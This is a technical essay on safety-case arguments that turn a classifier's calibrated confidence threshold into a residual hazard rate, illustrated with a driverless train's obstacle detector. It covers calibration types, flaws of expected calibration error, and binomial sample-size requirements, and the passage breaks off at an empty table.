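# Deriving Residual Hazard Rates from Calibrated Confidence in Safety Arguments

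## The argument from a confidence threshold to a hazard rate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Manufacturers and operators of trains, aircraft and nuclear plants write them for the assessors and authorities who decide whether a system may run. Engineers have recently begun writing them for systems that contain machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) provides reusable argument patterns for these safety cases, and *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes safe.trAIn, a research project that aims to produce a safety case for a driverless regional train.

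A learned model makes mistakes that nobody can foresee individually, so the writer of a safety case for it has to show that the dangerous ones are rare. One way to do this uses the score between 0 and 1 that many classifiers attach to each prediction. Designers let the system act only when that score is high. Suppose predictions scored 0.999 are right 999 times in 1,000. A system that acts only at 0.999 or above is then wrong at most once in 1,000 actions, and a short calculation converts that error rate into dangerous events per hour. The argument needs six premises, some much harder to establish than others.

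### A train that brakes when the score is low

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, say that people in machine learning often wrongly think a neural network can itself be made safe, when safety is a property of the whole car or train and the network is a small part of it. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, describe how a fault in the network becomes a hazard of the whole system. A car meets an unfamiliar road sign that requires it to stop. The network misclassifies the sign because its training data contained no similar ones, and the car drives on. If the network instead confuses the sign with another that also requires stopping, the misclassification does no harm.

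In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) studied a driverless freight train that travels at up to 120 km/h on an open network, where people, vehicles and fallen trees can end up on the track. The hazard is that the obstacle detector signals "no obstacle" when there is one. They set the tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate of such events that a standard or authority would accept, at 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in ten million hours of operation. This rate corresponds to the third of four safety integrity levels, which grade how reliable a safety function must be. A passenger train might need a lower tolerable rate, since a collision would endanger more people. The designers must show that the residual hazard rate, the rate that remains after all safety measures, is below the tolerable rate.

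Gleirscher and colleagues concluded from published performance figures that a single learned detector could not reach this target, and they combined several. The argument from a threshold is easier to follow with their design stripped down to one camera and one neural network. For each image the network outputs a prediction, "clear" or "obstacle", together with a confidence score S. In most classifiers the score comes from a formula called softmax. The network computes a raw value a for each possible answer, takes the exponential of each, and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

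v(c) = exp(a(c)) / Σ exp(a(j))

S is the largest of the resulting numbers. They add up to one, as probabilities do, but the formula doesn't ensure that they match how often the network is right. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain that S tends to be too high because the training labels put all the probability on the correct answer, so training rewards extreme outputs.

The designers then choose an acceptance threshold t, for instance 0.999. The train proceeds if the prediction is "clear" and S is at least t. It brakes if the prediction is "obstacle", and as a fallback it also brakes whenever S is below t, whatever the prediction. Fallbacks differ between systems. In some, a person takes over. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vehicle that follows another at a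 short distance and uses a learned estimate of the grip under the leading vehicle's tyres. When the uncertainty of that estimate exceeds a fixed limit, a supervising component replaces the estimate with the worst-case value, and the gap between the vehicles widens.

### The six premises

Written out for the train, the argument runs as follows.

1. The score is calibrated: of the predictions scored 0.9, 90% are correct, and the same agreement holds at every other score.
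2. The train acts on a prediction only when S is at or above t.
3. A finite sample of labelled images has established that the score is calibrated.
4. Operation resembles the test: the mix of images and true answers on the line is the mix from which the sample came.
5. Below t, the fallback is safe.
6. The engineers know how many decisions the system makes per hour and what share of its errors are harmful.

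Conclusion: the residual hazard rate is below a stated figure.

Calibration and the threshold together do the mathematical work. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, illustrate calibration with lung scans: among patients to whom the model assigns a cancer risk of 0.7, 70% should go on to develop cancer within six years. (Statisticians distinguish stronger and weaker kinds of calibration.) For the train it means that a prediction with score s is wrong with probability 1 − s. Averaging over all the predictions that pass the threshold gives

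P(wrong | S ≥ t) = E[1 − S | S ≥ t] ≤ 1 − t

With t at 0.999, the right-hand side is one in a thousand. The true error rate will usually be lower, because many accepted scores lie well above the threshold. If they average 0.9997, calibration implies three errors in ten thousand. This step is mathematically valid, so any objection has to concern another part of the argument.

The calibration premise is hard to establish because it covers every image the train could ever meet, while the engineers have a finite number of labelled images, taken on particular days on particular lines. The argument also relies on a fallback premise that is easy to overlook. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* that counting only the errors above the threshold makes sense on the assumption that the system has a safe backup, such as a vehicle that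 can slow down and stop. Without one, the cases below the threshold must be included in the hazard count. A low score also does not tell the designers which backup to build. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) notes that uncertainty estimates in general can indicate that an output is unreliable without indicating the correct fallback action. Braking is a fairly good fallback for a freight train but a less obvious one for a car in fast traffic.

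The share of errors that are harmful needs its own analysis, because some of a classifier's errors do more harm than others. Missing an obstacle can kill people, whereas reporting one that isn't there delays the train by a few minutes. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a 40 mph sign, where misreading it as 30 matters much less than misreading it as 70.

Researchers have formalized related arguments. The top claim in *The missing link* (2021) is an upper limit on the probability that a vehicle crashes because one named component misperceived something, so misperceptions that don't cause a crash are not counted. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) bounds the probability of an unsafe outcome by the probability that a run reaches an unsafe state multiplied by the probability that the classifier fails to flag that state when it first occurs.

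### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose the camera delivers 100,000 images and 80,000 of them score at or above the threshold. The share of all cases that reach the threshold is the coverage, q, here 0.8. Of the 80,000 predictions acted on, 80 are wrong. There are two ways to turn those 80 errors into a rate:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selective error: wrong predictions among the cases acted on | 80 / 80,000 | 0.1% |
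| Remaining error rate: cases both acted on and wrong, among all cases | 80 / 100,000 | 0.08% |

The remaining error rate equals coverage times selective error. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues) introduced the term "remaining error rate" while comparing ways of computing scores. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls selective error "selective risk" and the remaining error rate "generalized risk", and gives each a use. A patient whose scan the system has accepted needs the selective error, which is the chance that the accepted result is wrong. The remaining error rate is useful for judging the system as a whole, before knowing which cases it will accept.

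The selective error and the remaining error rate are close at a coverage of 0.8, but they differ more as coverage falls. Suppose the designers raise the threshold until only 20,000 images pass, and 20 of those are wrong. The selective error is still 0.1%, so each decision to proceed is as risky as before, but the remaining error rate has dropped to 0.02% because the train now brakes most of the time. If the train never moved, the remaining error rate would be zero. Henne and colleagues therefore also report the share of all cases that are both acted on and correct.

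The conversion to hazards multiplies either the selective error by the number of decisions acted on, or the remaining error rate by the number of all images. An engineer who multiplies the remaining error rate by the number of decisions acted on gets q times the correct result, where q is the coverage. At a coverage of 0.2, the result is one fifth of the correct value.

Neither rate is the probability of missing an obstacle, and treating either as that probability can cause a far larger error. For example, if one image in 10,000 shows an obstacle, a detector that labels every image "clear" with a score of 0.9999 is perfectly calibrated, because it is right 9,999 times in 10,000. Fisch and colleagues note more generally that a model that always outputs the average frequency is calibrated but not necessarily accurate. The detector's score exceeds a threshold of 0.999 every time and its selective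 error is 0.01%, yet it misses every obstacle. Counting wrong decisions per hour would still reveal these misses, but multiplying the number of obstacles per hour by the selective error would give a hazard rate ten thousand times too low.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

An engineer who reports "99.9% confidence in the detector" could mean any of three things.

The first is the confidence score, a number that the model attaches to one prediction about one image.

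A confidence level describes a statistical procedure. When engineers test a sample of images and compute the largest error rate still compatible with the results, they get an upper confidence bound. A level of 95% means that the procedure, repeated on many fresh samples, would produce a bound at or above the true error rate at least 95% of the time. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, use a toy classifier to show how the confidence level differs from the error rate. The classifier sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number. At the lowest safety integrity level, the whole system may fail in at most 10% of the cases where it has to work. Braband and Schäbe allot half of that to the hardware and half, 0.05, to the classifier. They then split the classifier's share equally, with 0.025 for misclassification and a separate 0.025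 for the chance that the limits they estimated from the sample are wrong, so doubt about the estimate reduces the misclassification rate they can allow. They add that treating this chance as a probability requires a Bayesian reading.

Assurance confidence is the strength of an assessor's justification for believing a claim in the safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues organise it around "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might fail, such as gaps in the hazard analysis, tests that covered too little, or bias in the people who wrote the case. An assessor weighs each doubt and decides how strongly to believe the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the arithmetic for this as "very much a research topic", and in many situations the outcome is a word such as "adequate" with no number.

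The three can legitimately appear together. Groß and colleagues define the certainty of an output as a lower bound on the probability that it is correct, justifiable at a given confidence level, so each output has two numbers with different meanings. Problems arise when one number is used for all three. The designers set the threshold at a score of 0.999. A test on labelled images supports calibration at a confidence level of 95%. The safety case then states 99.9% confidence that the train will not proceed towards an obstacle, and an assessor takes this as a degree of justified belief. Yet the score on a summer image does not show whether the test set included snow or whether anyone checked the labels.

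### Why designers want the argument

Safety engineering traditionally divides failures into random and systematic ones. Hardware failures are random, so engineers can obtain a rate by running a component for a long time and counting its failures. Software failures are systematic, since the same input and internal state produce the same wrong output every time. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that a rate makes little sense for software, because once engineers have found such a failure, they have no acceptable reason to leave it in. Standards therefore prescribe development practices for software, such as more thorough testing at higher integrity levels. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) confirms that the numerical targets apply only to random hardware faults and that every software fault counts as systematic.

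A neural network is software, but engineers cannot list its faults and remove them. Abrecht and colleagues observe that a network that labels every pixel of an image has too many possible functions from input to output for anyone to analyse exhaustively. Aravantinos and Schlicht propose treating neural network failures as a form of random failure. If a pedestrian in the image moves slightly to one side, the output may change, and engineers cannot predict which shifts will have this effect. They are ignorant about hardware in the same way, because two tests of a component that look identical differ in details nobody can observe.

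Once errors are treated as random, they can be assigned a rate, and that rate can be limited. Braband and Schäbe would count an AI system's errors toward the allowance for dangerous random failures. Gleirscher and colleagues likewise assign a residual probability to a trained network's classification errors. They concede that the current European railway standards make no provision for this, and rely instead on ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products.

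Not everyone accepts that a hazard rate can be derived from a confidence threshold. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), the scale and randomness of machine-learning models lead to novel failures that engineers cannot quantify as they do for conventional control systems. This objection is strongest for kinds of failure that have never occurred, because an error rate measured on past images does not cover obstacles absent from those images. For a fixed detector on a fixed line with a stable mix of images, an error rate is at least well defined, whether or not anyone can measure it.

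*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* estimates that learned models for common classification tasks are wrong between one time in ten and one time in a thousand, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) compares an error rate of about 1% for the best image classifiers on a standard benchmark with a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for each key component of an aircraft. Errors per image and failures per hour are different units, but a system that classifies many images an hour cannot easily meet that target with a 1% error rate. Designers can raise the confidence threshold without improving the network, accepting more braking in the hope of fewer errors among the remaining decisions.

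They could also measure those errors directly, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that accurate estimates of failure rates for reliable components require large amounts of data, which projects usually lack. A calibrated score seems to spare the engineers much of that measurement, since every prediction comes with an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

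## What kind of calibration the argument needs

The kind of calibration determines how much measurement a calibrated score makes unnecessary. No finite test set can confirm the strongest kind, but deriving an error rate from the score requires only a weak kind. Engineers usually report the expected calibration error, which at the values common in practice does not establish even this weak kind.

### From calibration to the bound

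P(correct | S = s) is the share of predictions with score s that are correct. If this share equals s at every score, the selective error is the mean of 1 − S over the accepted cases (those with S ≥ t), so it is at most 1 − t. Scores below t don't enter this mean, so a network can be badly miscalibrated at 0.6 without affecting the result if t is higher than 0.6.

Even calibration at every score above t is more than the step requires. Suppose half the accepted images score 0.9992 and half score 0.9998. The network is right on 99.98% of the images scored 0.9992 and on 99.92% of those scored 0.9998. Neither score matches its accuracy, but the averages agree: mean score and mean accuracy are both 0.9995, and the selective error is 0.05%, as calibration would predict. The bound therefore needs only an inequality between two averages over the accepted cases:

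E[S | S ≥ t] ≤ P(correct | S ≥ t)

The mean score must not exceed the accuracy. Since the mean score is at least t, the accuracy is then at least t. The bound still holds if the accuracy is higher than the mean score, and the only drawback is that the train brakes for some images it could safely have passed.

This weaker condition applies to one threshold at a time. If the designers in the example later raise t to 0.9995, only the images scored 0.9998 pass. Those are wrong 0.08% of the time, which exceeds the 0.05% limit implied by the new threshold. If a safety case relies on the average, the designers have to fix the threshold in advance or check the average above every threshold they might choose.

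### Calibration per class, per group and per input

The calibration premise pools the network's top predictions across all classes. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give an example of what this can hide. A model predicts disease 1 for half of all patients and disease 2 for the other half, always with a score of 0.6. The prediction is correct for 20% of the first group and all of the second. The pooled accuracy is 60%, so the model is perfectly calibrated in the pooled sense, but its score is too high for the first group and too low for the second. Gupta and Ramdas propose that the score should match the accuracy among predictions of the same class.

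They found a milder version of the problem in ResNet-50, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Predictions scored between 0.5 and 0.6 looked almost perfectly calibrated overall, but their accuracy was about 0.2 for one predicted class and 0.9 for another. Nearly 92% of the scores lay between 0.9 and 1.0, where the gap between score and accuracy was about 0.01 overall but about 0.05 for one class.

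A prediction of "obstacle" makes the train brake, whether or not it is correct, so the relevant error rate is the one among "clear" predictions that reach the threshold. If obstacles are rare, this rate can be low even when the classifier misses some of them. Pooled calibration limits the error rate among "clear" predictions only indirectly. If a class accounts for a share r of the accepted predictions, its error rate can be as high as (1 − t)/r, because every error might fall in that class. On an open line nearly all predictions are "clear", so r is close to 1 and pooling loosens the bound only slightly. By contrast, if one sign accounts for 2% of a road-sign classifier's accepted predictions, its error rate could be 5% while the pooled rate is 0.1%.

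Class-wise calibration requires the score of each class to match the frequency of that class, even when it is not the top prediction. Softmax scores add up to one, so a class that scores above 0.5 is always the top prediction. At a threshold of 0.999, class-wise calibration is therefore equivalent to calibration per predicted class. A threshold on the largest score does not need canonical calibration, which requires the entire list of scores to match the frequencies of all the classes jointly. According to Gupta and Ramdas, canonical calibration is infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes.

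The same arithmetic applies to groups of inputs. If 1% of the accepted images show snow, the error rate in snow can reach 10% without breaking a pooled bound of 0.1%. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a chosen family, even if the groups overlap. They were concerned with fairness. A bank could give every member of a poor community that community's average chance of repaying a mortgage, which is calibrated for the community but unfair to the members who would repay. A detector could likewise give all night images similar scores, although the few with oncoming headlights are much harder. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain that a small sample isn't enough to protect every conceivable subgroup, since that would amount to perfect prediction. They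 therefore restrict the family to fairly large groups that a simple computation can recognise from the input.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, to reduce the calibration error to ε, a learning method needs on the order of 1/ε² labelled cases without groups, and 1/ε³ for multicalibration if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. For ε = 0.01, that is roughly ten thousand cases versus a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a fixed list of groups, the number of cases stays on the order of 1/ε², but the list can be long, since ten yes-or-no conditions can divide the images into 1,024 cells.

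If the model were calibrated for each individual input, S would be the true probability of being right about this particular image. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that when no input ever repeats, an interval for an individual probability that is valid under every possible distribution must often extend to 0 or 1, and more data does not shrink it. This is because samples look the same whether every label is the result of a fair coin toss or half the images certainly show an obstacle and half certainly do not, with no visible pattern. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) shows that no test on finite data can decide whether a forecaster without built-in randomness is individually calibrated. The argument from a threshold doesn't need individual calibration, but a reader of the safety case may assume it. A bound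 of 0.1% describes the accepted images as a whole, and the chance of error on the next one may be far higher.

If the score varies continuously, test data cannot confirm even ordinary calibration at every exact score. Almost no two images share a score, so engineers never collect enough cases at 0.99937 to compute an accuracy there. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that a procedure must usually produce a limited number of score values if it guarantees close agreement between score and accuracy at each score for any data distribution. Engineers can check an average over a range of scores much more easily, because they can estimate it from a sample without assuming a particular distribution.

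| Kind of calibration | What has to agree | Role in the argument | Can test data check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction, at every score | Each score s and the accuracy among all predictions scored s | Sufficient if the system acts on every class | Only if the score takes a limited number of values |
| Top prediction, on average above t | Mean score must not exceed accuracy among accepted cases | Sufficient for one fixed threshold | Yes |
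| Per class | Score and accuracy among predictions of one class | Needed if the system acts on some classes only | Yes, on average above t |
| Within groups | Score and accuracy in each listed group | Needed for claims about night, snow and so on | Yes, for a short list of large groups |
| Individual input | Score and the true probability for that input | Not needed | No |

### Why a small ECE is not enough

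Published results usually summarise calibration with one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) made ECE the standard measure and reported that the networks of the time were miscalibrated. It also popularised temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence by dividing its raw outputs by a single constant before the softmax. Later researchers have kept the definition of ECE but found several faults in how people use it.

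The ECE is the average size of the gap between score and accuracy, taken over all cases:

ECE = E[ |S − P(correct | S)| ]

Suppose its true value is e. The selective error then equals the mean of 1 − S over the accepted cases plus the mean gap over those cases, counting the gap as positive where the score is too high. In the worst case all of the miscalibration lies above the threshold and has that sign. Only a share q of the cases is above the threshold, so the mean gap there can be as large as e/q, which gives

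P(wrong | S ≥ t) ≤ (1 − t) + e/q

With e = 0.01, q = 0.8 and t = 0.999, the bound is 0.001 + 0.0125, or 1.35%. With perfect calibration it would be 0.1%. For miscalibration to add no more than 0.1 percentage points, the ECE would have to be at most 0.0008. Raising the threshold can increase the bound, because coverage falls and e/q can grow by more than 1 − t shrinks. At a coverage of 0.2, the same ECE of 0.01 allows an error rate of about 5.1%.

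A small group of miscalibrated cases is enough to produce this worst case. Suppose 2% of cases score about 0.9995 but are right only 95% of the time, while every other score is perfectly calibrated. The gap in the tail is 0.0495, and 2% of that adds about 0.001 to the ECE, which would still be a very good ECE in practice. If the threshold is 0.999 and only these cases pass it, 5% of the accepted predictions are wrong, fifty times the 0.1% that the threshold implies.

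The ECE counts a gap of a given size equally at every score. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that a gap of 0.05 matters much more at 0.95 than at 0.55. At 0.55, overconfidence of 0.05 raises the error rate from 45% to 50%. At 0.95 it doubles the rate, from 5% to 10%, and at 0.999 it multiplies it by about fifty. *FALCON-Discover* (2026) describes the same problem from the user's side, where a model can look well calibrated in aggregate and still give high scores to a small group of wrong predictions. The paper reports strong concentrations of these errors on several benchmarks, though less consistently with stronger models.

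A large ECE does not prove that high scores are unreliable. *TSNBench* (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions about time-sensitive networking, a technology for industrial and vehicle networks. OpenAI's o3 had the highest ECE, 0.1951, so a designer choosing by ECE alone would have ranked it last, but it rarely gave a high score to a wrong answer. Six other models gave all their wrong answers scores in the top range, from 0.8 to 1.0.

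Rossellini and colleagues propose the cutoff calibration error, a measure better suited to threshold decisions. For each interval of scores, they sum correctness (1 or 0) minus score over the cases in the interval, then divide by the total number of cases. The cutoff error is the largest absolute value of this result across all intervals. It never exceeds the ECE, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel within an interval. For the interval from t to 1, a cutoff error of δ gives the bound (1 − t) + δ/q. This bound still divides δ by the coverage q, but engineers can estimate δ from data, with a sampling error that shrinks as the test set grows.

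One relaxed measure that doesn't work is "distance from calibration", which Rossellini and colleagues also examine. It measures how far a score is from the nearest perfectly calibrated one. For example, a detector that is right on three images in four and scores every image 0.75 is perfectly calibrated. If we lower the score by 0.001 on the images it gets right and raise it by 0.001 on those it gets wrong, the score is still within 0.001 of a calibrated one. But a system with a threshold of 0.75 now acts on exactly the images that the detector gets wrong.

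According to *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), the cutoff error supports good decisions only for monotone rules, which never switch from acting to not acting as the score rises. A single acceptance threshold is a monotone rule.

### Why binned estimates come out too low

The e in the formula is the true calibration error, which nobody can observe. Engineers estimate it by sorting test cases into bins by score, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and comparing the mean score with the accuracy in each bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, apart from sampling noise, binning can underestimate the calibration error but not overestimate it, because scores that are too high and too low cancel within a bin.

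A bin can look well calibrated even when the scores above the threshold are overconfident. Suppose half the predictions in a bin from 0.99 to 1.0 score 0.992 and are always right, while the other half score 0.9995 and are right 99.15% of the time. The bin's mean score and accuracy are both 0.99575, so it adds nothing to the estimated ECE. Yet a train with a threshold of 0.999 acts on the predictions scored 0.9995, which are wrong 0.85% of the time. Ten equal bins make the problem worse, because the top bin starts at 0.9, far below the threshold.

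Kumar and colleagues show that, for any choice of bins and any continuous score, they can construct data with a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. Their experiments suggest that the understatement is also substantial on real data. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, recalibrated it on 20,000 images and measured its calibration error on 25,000 others. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, the error appeared to be about 0.02. Finer bins showed that it was at least twice that, and it may be higher still because every binned figure is a lower limit.

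One solution is to restrict the score to a few values. Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its bin, so the binned error is the true error. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that histogram binning can guarantee calibration without assumptions about the data, whereas methods that keep distinct scores distinct, such as temperature scaling, cannot. Histogram binning needs more labelled data, in proportion to the number of bins. Kumar and colleagues reduce the amount needed by first fitting a smooth curve and then averaging the curve's values within each bin.

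### Measuring errors at high scores

Several studies from 2026 look directly at wrong predictions with high scores. Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR), which weights each error by how improbable its score made it:

CSR = (1/N) × the sum of 1/(1 − S) over all wrong predictions

With N test cases, an error at a score of 0.9 adds 10/N to the CSR, and one at 0.999 adds 1,000/N. If the scores are calibrated, the CSR should be close to 1. A CSR of 10 means that the observed errors would be expected in a calibrated data set ten times as large. In the example where 2% of cases score 0.9995 and 5% of those are wrong, the CSR is near 3, which is a clear warning, while the ECE is 0.001. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that, for any N test cases with at least one error, some assignment of scores makes the ECE smaller than 1/N and the CSR arbitrarily large.

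The full ratio averages over all scores, so it still isn't the right quantity for an argument about one threshold. Suppose scores below t are too low, and errors there are half as frequent as the scores imply. The 2% of cases scored 0.9995 could then be wrong 1.3% of the time while the CSR stays at 1. Computing the ratio over the accepted cases alone solves this. Each accepted error contributes at least 1/(1 − t), so the selective error is at most (1 − t) times the restricted ratio. If that ratio is 1 or less, the selective error is at most 1 − t, which is the bound the argument needs.

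Martin-Maroto and colleagues applied the CSR to 15 data sets, using a classifier built from decision trees. They called a set of scores risky if the ratio exceeded 1 by more than one standard deviation.

| Treatment of the scores | Risky data sets | More than three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from score to accuracy | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
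| Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

One standard deviation is a lenient test, because perfectly calibrated scores would exceed it about one time in six under the normal approximation. The three cases for Platt scaling are therefore hardly more than chance would produce. The result for isotonic regression is much too strong to be chance. When all the calibration cases on its top step are correct, the method assigns that step a score of exactly 1, and a single later error there makes the ratio enormous.

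Rossellini and colleagues prove that isotonic regression drives the cutoff error towards zero as data accumulate, and they construct a case where Platt scaling never becomes calibrated. Their findings seem to conflict with the result above because the cutoff error and the CSR measure different things. One error among 5,000 cases scored 1 barely changes the cutoff error, and its rate of 0.02% is well below the 0.1% allowed at a threshold of 0.999. The same error makes the CSR huge because a score of 1 implies no chance of error. The cutoff error is more relevant when the safety case claims a bound of 1 − t. The CSR matters more if the safety case uses the scores themselves, for instance by claiming the mean of 1 − S as the error rate.

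Guard models, which screen the prompts and answers of language models for harmful content, show how far current classifiers are from the required precision. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared their own LLaDA-Guard with twelve others. Most guard models predict the word "safe" or "unsafe" directly, whereas LLaDA-Guard computes how probable the text would be under each label and compares the two. It had the lowest average ECE over seven benchmarks, 0.0875, against 0.1091 for WildGuard and 0.1384 for the largest Qwen3Guard. Even with an ECE of 0.0875, the formula allows an error rate of 11% above the threshold at a coverage of 0.8. LLaDA-Guard's ECE also ranged from 0.019 on one benchmark to 0.160 on another, so calibration may not hold after conditions change.

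Lek and colleagues also report an "overconfident error rate", the share of all examples that a model gets wrong with a score above 0.9. In the terms of the train example, this is a remaining error rate at a threshold of 0.9, not a selective error. LLaDA-Guard had a low overconfident error rate and a low ECE. Qwen3Guard was substantially higher on both, although it was the best at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones. Good ranking therefore doesn't show that a particular score is accurate as a probability.

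*CropCop* (2026) describes a plant-health classifier with 120 classes. A compressed version made 82 wrong predictions with a score above 0.95, 18 above 0.99 and none above 0.999. Designers hope for this decline in errors, although zero errors in a finite test do not mean an error rate of zero. Language models that state their own confidence scores can do far worse. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested several of them on prediction-market questions. GPT-5.2-XHigh gave 104 predictions a score of 0.9 or more, and 33.7% of those were right. Claude gave only 20 predictions such a score, and 70% were right.

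### Scores with too few values

A score can also be too coarse for the threshold the argument needs. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) tested nine language models that users can query without seeing their internals. The models answered yes-or-no questions from three benchmarks and stated a score with each answer. Sun, Sun and Geng then counted the distinct scores in each of 25 combinations of model and benchmark, because moving a threshold has an effect only when it crosses one of those scores.

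The models used between 1 and 13 distinct confidence values, with a median of 6, and in the median combination 58% of the cases shared a single value. If the two highest values a model ever states are 0.95 and 1, thresholds of 0.96, 0.99 and 0.999 all accept the same cases, so the designers cannot lower the error rate among those cases by raising the threshold further. Having few values has one advantage. With six values, engineers can measure the accuracy at each of them, so the impossibility result for continuous scores no longer applies.

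Recalibration cannot fix the coarseness, because it maps equal scores to equal scores. Asking for three decimals made the scores worse at separating the two classes in all six combinations where Sun and colleagues tried it, which suggests that the extra digits were noise. For two of the nine models, the probabilities assigned to the words "Yes" and "No" were also available. These take many more values, but between 65% and 94% of the resulting scores were above 0.99, the range where a strict threshold would have to distinguish them. Temperature scaling spreads these scores out without changing their order, so it helps only if the system rounds its scores or picks thresholds from a fixed list.

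The most fine-grained scores came from asking the model ten different sub-questions about each case and combining the answers with a fitted formula. The median number of distinct values rose from 6 to 228, and the largest group of tied cases shrank from 58% to 3%. This method takes ten queries per decision, and more thresholds did not reliably reduce errors. When error rates were compared across all levels of coverage, the single stated score did better in 12 of the 25 combinations and the combined score in 10. The stated score tended to do better for the stronger models. Sun and colleagues used error budgets of 5% and 10%. Their test sets, with only about 300 examples each, were too small to support a budget of 0.1%.

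## How many labelled cases are needed to support the bound

A model that is wrong once in a hundred cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error, so a perfect result on 300 cases is compatible with an error rate of 1%. Supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free cases. That figure assumes that the engineers fixed the threshold beforehand, that the cases are independent and that their labels are correct. Engineers often need many more cases, and wrong labels can make a limit impossible to support however many they collect.

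### The exact binomial bound

Suppose the engineers have fixed the threshold and collected n labelled images that score at or above it. The network is wrong on E of them. If the true selective error were u, the probability of seeing E errors or fewer would be

P(at most E errors) = Σ C(n, i) × u^i × (1 − u)^(n − i), summed over i = 0, …, E

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i images out of n. This probability falls steadily as u rises. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of u at which it reaches δ, the risk of a wrong bound that the engineers will accept. At a confidence level of 95%, δ is 0.05.

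For example, one error in 3,000 accepted images is an observed rate of 0.03%. But a network with a true error rate of 0.1% would make at most one error in about 20% of such tests, so the engineers can't rule that rate out. At a true rate of 0.158%, the probability falls to 5%, so 0.158% is the 95% upper confidence bound.

With no errors at all, only the term (1 − u)^n is left. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

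u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Turned round, the formula gives the number of error-free cases for a chosen limit:

| Limit on the selective error | Error-free accepted cases | Total to label at coverage 0.8 | Total to label at coverage 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 3,744 | 14,975 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 37,445 | 149,780 |
| 0.00001 | about 300,000 | about 375,000 | about 1.5 million |

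Each total is the number of accepted cases divided by the coverage. If the threshold is already fixed, engineers can reduce the labelling by running the network first and sending only the accepted images to the labellers.

Dividing the required number of accepted cases by the coverage gives a labelled set that contains enough accepted cases only on average. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang et al., 2026) describes a test that needs 29 accepted cases at a coverage of 0.5. With 58 labelled cases, the chance of getting at least 29 is only about 55%. In the train example, 3,744 images have about an even chance of containing at least 2,995 accepted ones, while 3,820 almost certainly contain that many.

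A good network can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true selective error is 0.05%, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 images without an error. Even at 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, it fails about one time in four. The engineers can plan for this by allowing some errors in a larger sample. About 4,740 accepted images with one error support the same 0.1% limit, as do 6,300 with two or 7,750 with three. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which drops the assumption that test runs are independent, likewise finds that one more failure greatly increases the number of runs a self-driving car needs.

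Testers have to choose the number of images and the number of errors they will allow before the test begins. Suppose they plan to pass a network if it makes no errors on 2,995 images, but they find one error and continue to 4,742 images, passing the network if they find no more. A network with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% would pass at the first stage 5% of the time and at the second stage another 2.6% of the time, so the real confidence level is about 92% instead of 95%.

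### Small margins and many groups

Priye and colleagues calculate how many accepted cases a system needs for an 80% chance of passing. In their main example, the error rate limit is 0.10, and δ is 0.05 for all groups together. A group might be one software tool that an agent calls, or one category of patient. With J groups, each has to pass at δ/J, because the risks of a wrong certificate add up across groups.

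| Groups | True error rate | Accepted cases per group | Accepted cases in all |
|---|---|---|---|
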